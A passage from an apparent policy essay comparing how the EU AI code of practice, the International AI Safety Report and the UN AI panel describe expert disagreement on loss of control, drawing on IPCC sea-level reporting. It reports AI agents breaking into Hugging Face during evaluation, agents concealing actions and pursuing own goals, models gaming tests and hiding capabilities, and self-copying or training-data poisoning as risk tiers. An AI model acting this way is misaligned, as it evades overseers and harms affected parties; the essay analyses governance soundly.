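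The company must then define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. One example in the third draft was a model that sabotages future models by poisoning their training data. The company may continue developing or selling its model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it.

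Outside experts are supposed to test the model too. The first draft committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final text keeps this duty but allows exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through it. It can also skip it if it searches early, finds no qualified evaluator, and takes the extra uncertainty into account.

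This is much more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001, but the experts' disagreement still affects where companies set their tiers. The two developers discussed under that standard, which put the chance of losing control at 10% and 0.1%, must now both run tests. The worried company might set its highest tier at a model that tries to copy itself in a laboratory, and the sceptical one at a model that succeeds in copying itself outside the laboratory. If both companies' models try to copy themselves in a laboratory and fail, only the worried company has to act.

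The AI Office can challenge a tier it finds too lenient, but companies don't have to use a common scale. The chairs removed the common-scale requirement from the third draft because it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers differently. That freedom probably made the chapter easier to sign, but it makes the results harder to compare.

The code handles disagreements about the future more usefully, by requiring each company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached, and to explain its assumptions. The company can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities. A sceptical company therefore has to put its forecast in writing, and the AI Office can later check whether it was right. In March 2025 the chairs limited these forecasts to dangerous capabilities, because participants had told them that outcomes such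 as widespread economic damage were harder to predict.

Samwald and colleagues also address how much evidence a rule needs. They invoke the precautionary principle for risks where science "does not yet permit a complete assessment", and ask companies to consider current trends in AI development. The Center for Data Innovation had requested nearly the opposite. A company that signed the chapter can't object that loss of control has never happened, but it can still conclude from its tests that the chance is low.

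### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

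These powers apply equally to companies that signed the code and those that didn't. Before August 2026, a company that refused to assess loss of control risked mainly criticism, but now it may have to defend that decision to a regulator that can take its model off the European market.

The code was designed for events like the break-in at Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, had agreed to sign it. The chapter covers development as well as release, so it applies to the incident even though the agents were under evaluation at the time. A signatory must reassess its safety framework if an incident or near miss suggests that the risks from its models are no longer acceptable. This applies even if the incident involved a similar model from another company, so Anthropic and Google had reason to review their own frameworks too.

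The public may learn little about such reassessments. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of any updated framework within five working days of confirming it, but they have to publish information only if doing so helps assess or reduce a risk. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether a company tightened its tiers considerably after the break-in or decided that better cybersecurity was enough.

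The code will also need to change. In the third draft, the chairs recommended that the AI Office encourage a full review every two years, which would put the first in the summer of 2027. Hugging Face welcomed regular updates because they would let companies concentrate on present dangers instead of guessing what AI would be like years later. People worried about catastrophe can support the same timetable because it gives them a chance to add new dangers as they emerge.

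The chairs proposed emergency updates to prevent an "imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm" when waiting two years would be too slow. The AI Office would check afterwards whether the update had been necessary. But signatories must agree to each update separately, so a company that didn't believe there was an emergency could decline to sign the update.

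## Scientific panels on climate and AI

The chairs of the European code had to decide what companies must do about loss of control. Members of a scientific panel only have to describe the danger, so they can publish without agreeing on how likely it is. But they still have to decide what to leave out, and readers may take an omission as reassurance. Climate scientists have faced this problem for decades, and researchers have studied one of their omissions closely.

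### The sea-level range of 2007

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by between 18 and 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending partly on how much greenhouse gas people emitted. It assumed that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would keep flowing into the ocean at roughly the rate of 1993 to 2003. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers there speeding up, but the available models couldn't reproduce this, so the IPCC left any further acceleration out of the range.

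They didn't hide the omission. They explained in the text that if the flow increased in proportion to temperature, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres. They could not rule out more, and thought they understood the process too poorly to give an upper bound. But people tend to remember a range better than the sentences underneath it. The IPCC's previous range, from 2001, had been 9 to 88 centimetres. Someone who compared only the numbers would have concluded that the worst case had improved by 29 centimetres, just when the news about the ice was getting worse. (Part of the narrowing did come from better information about other causes of sea-level rise.)

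Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist who had worked on IPCC reports, criticised the result that year with three colleagues in *The Limits of Consensus*. They argued that seeking consensus draws attention to the numbers for expected outcomes, which policymakers then fixate on. With the basic science well established, they thought policymakers also needed to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus might exclude or play down. They wanted the IPCC to weigh theory, observations and evidence from ancient climates about as heavily as computer models, and to survey experts formally where the models were weak.

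Leaving faster ice flow out of the 2007 report's range was defensible. Without a working model, any upper bound would have been partly guesswork, and opponents of climate policy would have attacked it. But the report could have included a second range that covered faster ice flow and was labelled as rough.

Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed IPCC authors to find out why the number was missing, and reported the results in *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012). In 2001 the IPCC authors had agreed that West Antarctica was very unlikely to lose a large amount of ice this century. New observations then undermined that agreement, and nothing replaced it. The interviews also suggested that the number was missing partly because of how the IPCC chose its authors and how they worked together in their writing groups. So the way a panel organises its work, as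 well as what scientists know, can affect whether it gives a number.

### Whether scientists err towards understatement

*Climate Change Prediction* (Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer, 2013) examined whether scientists habitually underestimate the effects of warming, by reviewing studies that compared earlier projections with what happened. It found that scientists had underestimated at least some important effects, and had overestimated less often. The paper calls this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggests that it comes from scientific norms that reward restraint, scepticism and dispassion.

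The evidence in these three studies supports a tendency, but not a very precise one. The studies discuss selected cases, and they aren't independent, because Oppenheimer helped write all three. The IPCC has also overstated a danger. One chapter of its 2007 assessment said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim the IPCC had to withdraw in 2010.

*What lies beneath*, an advocacy paper on climate risk, goes further and calls the IPCC's caution "dangerously misleading", attributing it to pressure from political and vested interests. Brysse and colleagues put more emphasis on scientists' own habits. If governments cause the understatement, an AI panel can avoid it by not letting them approve the text, but independence from governments won't help much if the cause is scientists themselves.

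Another group of eleven scientists asked the IPCC to write a separate special report on catastrophic climate change, including the collapse of society and human extinction, according to an Associated Press story in the South China Morning Post. They called the subject "dangerously underexplored", even though such outcomes may be unlikely. The IPCC's programme for its current round of assessments includes only one special report, on cities.

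### A range and a warning

The IPCC did change how it presents sea-level rise.

| Report | Projected rise across all scenarios | What the authors did about rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm by 2100 | Judged a large loss from West Antarctica very unlikely this century |
| 2007 | 18–59 cm by the 2090s | Left faster ice flow out of the range |
| 2013 | 26–82 cm by 2081–2100 | Included some faster flow, and wrote that a collapse in Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre |
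| 2021 | 28–101 cm by 2100 | Gave a separate figure approaching 2 metres |

The starting dates and methods differ, so the ranges are only roughly comparable. The 2021 report is the most useful model for AI. It gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres for sea-level rise under very high emissions. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least two in three, so the chance of a rise outside that range could be as high as one in three. The report also said that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, and labelled this "low confidence". The higher figure was based partly on a formal survey of ice experts, an approach much like the one Oppenheimer and colleagues had suggested fourteen years earlier.

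Different readers need different figures. A town planning a beach car park can use the likely range, since flooding there would do little harm. The operator of a coastal nuclear power station should look at the 2-metre figure. The authors could tell the operator about this extreme outcome without agreeing on how probable it was.

### Loss of control in three editions

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report*, lists losing control of AI among the worst possible outcomes, along with large-scale unemployment and terrorism. It concludes that there was "no consensus among experts" on how likely these outcomes were or when they might happen. It reports that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.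 It also reports broad agreement that the AI systems of the time posed no significant risk of this kind.

The first full edition, published in January 2025, kept the three positions, except that the middle group now saw a "modest" likelihood instead of a low one. It also discussed more evidence, because researchers had observed modest progress in the abilities that would help models undermine human control.

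In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still reported that opinion varied greatly and judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. They also reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so developers might unknowingly release a dangerous model. This makes the judgment about existing systems less reassuring, because it depends on such tests.

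The section on loss of control also grew, from about three pages in the interim report to eight in the 2026 edition, or from 11% to 15% of the chapter on risks. So the discussion of evidence expanded considerably, while the description of expert opinion hardly changed. A minister who read all three editions would learn that experts disagree, but couldn't tell from those summary sentences whether a tenth of the field or half finds loss of control implausible.

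### Who dissented in 2024

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views". Bengio and the secretariat tried to reach consensus among the expert advisory panel and offered to note any remaining disagreements. Only one of the 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, appears on the page.

Seoighe found the report's general tone "excessively negative". He worried that readers would think the future was bleak whatever anyone did, which might make policymakers take the report less seriously. He also wanted later editions to cover the effects of AI on education, the information people receive and democratic processes, and to discuss how human rights assessments could reduce risks before anyone builds or releases a system. He considered the absence of these assessments a significant omission.

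The report contained no estimate of the danger of loss of control, so he had none to dispute. This is probably one reason the page is so short. Someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy and someone who thinks it is likely can both accept a sentence saying experts disagree. The other 31 members may have been satisfied with the text, or had objections they didn't think worth recording.

Seoighe's complaint about tone is almost the opposite of what Oppenheimer and colleagues said about the IPCC. Both could be right, because climate scientists may hold back for fear of seeming alarmist, while a report on AI safety may attract people who are already worried. Seoighe was also making a point about persuasion rather than accuracy, since a gloomy report can be correct and still discourage its readers.

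The contents of the 2026 edition include no page of differing views. Bengio and colleagues say the advisory panel gave only technical feedback, so its members had less reason to register a general dissent. Still, such a page takes up almost no space, and without one outsiders can't tell whether any nominees objected.

### Emerging risks and scenarios

The 2026 edition also moved further from what Seoighe had asked for. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The interim report had 13 headings for separate risks, and the 2026 edition has eight.

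Bengio and colleagues gave two main reasons for narrowing the edition's scope. Uncertainty is greatest at the frontier of AI, so careful analysis is especially valuable there, and other bodies, including the UN's panel, could cover the wider effects. The edition still kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. They also said what they had removed and where readers might find it, which the IPCC could not do for the ice missing from its 2007 sea-level range.

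The writers also used new research from the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to give more specific scenarios and forecasts. They thought that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or stop, perhaps for lack of data or energy. They also thought it could plausibly continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research.

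This helps experts who disagree to write a single report, because each of them can say what would follow from a scenario without endorsing it. Readers can also track which scenarios become more relevant over time. By the autumn of 2026, with AI already accelerating some research, the fastest scenario looked much more relevant than it had in February. But the scenarios describe what AI might be able to do, not how much more dangerous the fastest one would be. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel later estimated that difference for catastrophes in general, so the next edition could include such figures beside each scenario.

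### The UN panel's preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose mandate includes documenting disagreement, discussed loss of control several times in its July 2026 preliminary report.

In the strongest passage, from the executive summary, the panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In a later section on AI agents, it wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, that loss of control becomes more likely as AI helps build more capable AI, and that oversight can't yet deal reliably with models that hide their abilities or intentions. In a chapter on security, it listed loss of control as a prominent risk and called keeping agents controllable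 an unsolved problem.

The panel did not give the range of expert views on loss of control in its report, or mention that experts disagree about it. That is odd for a body with this mandate, especially since the panel did present the disagreement about AI's economic effects. It reported one forecast that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, others in which the economy would grow by an extra 5% to 7%, and a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also cited a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, and noted that most of their disagreement remained even when they assumed the same progress in AI.

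The panel also listed evidence gaps, where it could "not yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The list has seven entries, including jobs, the environment and the use of AI by terrorists to develop biological weapons, but not loss of control. The panel called the entries examples, so the omission may not mean much. But a careful reader could still conclude that scientists were more certain about losing control of AI than about its effect on employment, when the reverse is surely true.

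Panel members who would have estimated the danger very differently, including sceptics, could have accepted all of this wording. "May lead to" is compatible with a chance of one in a million, and a risk that grows significantly can still be tiny. The IPCC defines its words for likelihood, so readers know what "likely" means in its reports, but the UN panel gave no such scale for these phrases.

### What the co-chairs said themselves

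The co-chairs were blunter in the press release that accompanied the report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Bengio said that science can't guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high, and that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits. Guterres added that the consequences of waiting were getting worse and urged leaders to act without delay.

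The body of the report contains no judgement that the risk to the human species is too high. Whether a risk is too high depends on what people are willing to accept, which is partly a question of values, and the panel's mandate excludes prescribing policy. Ressa was entitled to a personal view, and the press release attributed the words to her. But many more people will see the quotation than read the 60-page report, and they may assume all 40 members agreed with it.

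The wording of the main finding also changed. In the body of its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that methods of evaluation and governance "are not keeping pace" with AI. On the report's web page, the "central warning" is that safeguards "cannot keep pace". More money and effort could fix the problem described in the body, but the web page's wording suggests that nobody can fix it.

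Bengio had used the same technique more carefully in January 2025. OpenAI announced striking test results for a new model after the *International AI Safety Report* had been written, so he added a note in his own name telling readers that AI had advanced since then. He gave a specific reason for departing from the agreed text, and readers could judge it for themselves.

### The September brief

Two months after the preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did describe the disagreement, in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, quote its explanation that no reliable estimate exists and that some experts find human marginalisation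 or extinction plausible while others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely".

This is a clear improvement on July, though it still doesn't show how many experts are on each side. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also stressed in its press release that it did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. A similar caveat would have been useful beside the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range.

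The rest of the press release was less restrained. It described the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling" and called it a grave concern that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel was more cautious on the summary page, where it presented the incident as a warning about "one possible route" to losing control.

Tucker and colleagues object to the whole approach. They think the agents did what anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They also think the panel, by discussing the agents' motives, treated a company's negligence as a technical mystery. They would hold the company liable, which doesn't require agreement about extinction.

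The panel has a good point about liability. People who fear a catastrophe and people who find the idea absurd can both want a company to pay for a break-in. But liability can't be the whole answer, because no company could pay for the largest disasters, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. The panel itself noted that some losses would be too large for one firm to cover.

Tucker and colleagues also treat it as settled that AI agents have no intentions, and that it is therefore a mistake to say they lie or cheat. Many of the experts in Field's survey would agree, but the group who see advanced AI as an agent would not. The panel tried to avoid this argument by explaining that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour. Tucker and colleagues reply that it didn't keep to this, for instance when it wrote that agents had "willingly" taken a risk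 for the benefit of their group, and that word does imply intention.

### What each technique tells a policymaker

The panels have used six ways of writing about something their members don't agree on.

| Technique | Example | What a policymaker learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a range | The UN panel on economic growth | How far apart the estimates are | What might happen outside the range |
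| Reporting disagreement | The *International AI Safety Report* on loss of control | That the question is open | How many experts hold each view |
| Conditional wording | "May lead to catastrophic outcomes" | That the authors consider it possible | Whether they mean 10% or 0.001% |
| Scope exclusion | Faster ice flow in 2007 | Very little | Whether the authors thought it unimportant or couldn't agree |
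| Minority statement | Seoighe's objections | Who disagrees, and why | Who had doubts but kept quiet |
| Chair's message | Ressa's statement | What one well-informed person thinks | Whether the other members agree |

Suppose a minister is considering the safeguard from the earlier worked example, which costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50. It is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. Being told that "experts disagree" or that a catastrophe "may" happen doesn't help the minister judge whether the chance is that high.

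Even a very wide range helps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics ended with a median of 0.12% and the worried experts with 20%. From these figures, the minister can see that the decision depends on whom to believe, but also that any equally effective safeguard costing less than 0.06 units would be worth buying on either view, since 0.12% of 50 is 0.06. The minister could adopt the cheap measures at once and spend some money on finding out who is right.

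A panel can report experts' estimates without endorsing them. The usual objection is that such numbers look more scientific than they are. Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction as an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire, and the panel was right to say that it had no reliable estimate. But it could print the survey medians with their dates and definitions and mark them "low confidence", as the IPCC did with its 2-metre figure.

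Unlike a numerical range, a minority statement can contain an argument. If a sceptic on the UN panel wrote a page explaining why loss of control is very unlikely, and a worried member wrote another, readers would learn what the dispute is about. The main drawback is that signing a minority statement alone takes some courage.

Scope exclusion is the least informative technique unless the panel explains it. The UN panel explained one exclusion well. It left out autonomous weapons and any military side of biological and chemical misuse, and told readers that the General Assembly's resolution limits it to non-military uses of AI. Readers are therefore unlikely to mistake the omission for a finding that military AI is safe.

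### One panel or two

Bengio and colleagues intended their narrower report to complement the UN's, and the division of labour makes sense. The UN panel covers seven broad fields, from farming to children's rights, so it could give loss of control only a few short passages, while a specialised group can examine one danger thoroughly. The eleven climate scientists wanted roughly this from the IPCC, because a general assessment has little room for unlikely disasters.

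A universal panel has other strengths. Its members come from countries such as Burkina Faso and Cabo Verde as well as from those that build AI, and can point out problems that safety specialists might never notice. For example, the preliminary report describes a translation system that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia. A health minister in either country might reasonably consider this more urgent than loss of control over AI.

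The two panels overlap in their contributors and evidence, which makes them weaker checks on each other. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members have also worked on some edition of the *International AI Safety Report*: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. The UN panel cited the 2026 edition at least seven times, including in its main passages on the evidence dilemma and on aligning AI with human goals.

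Critics of the specialised report can argue that a group that studies only severe risks will tend to find them, and that harms such as discrimination get less attention once they are removed from the list of risks. The report also has weaker political backing than before. An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on its advisory panel in 2024, but the United States isn't among the countries named in the 2026 edition.

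The UN panel has faced a different accusation, that it has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. The charge is serious because the panel's authority depends on its independence, though it isn't obvious which way any bias would run. An investor in AI might want the panel to play down the danger, but Tucker and colleagues suspect that alarming stories about uncontrollable agents make the companies' products seem more powerful than they are. They also criticise the panel for being opaque.

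Merging the two panels would solve few of these problems, and it would leave governments with a single group of authors deciding what to omit. The UN panel can deal with one weakness sooner by stating plainly how far apart experts are on loss of control, as it has already done for economic growth. It could do this in its first comprehensive report, which is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.
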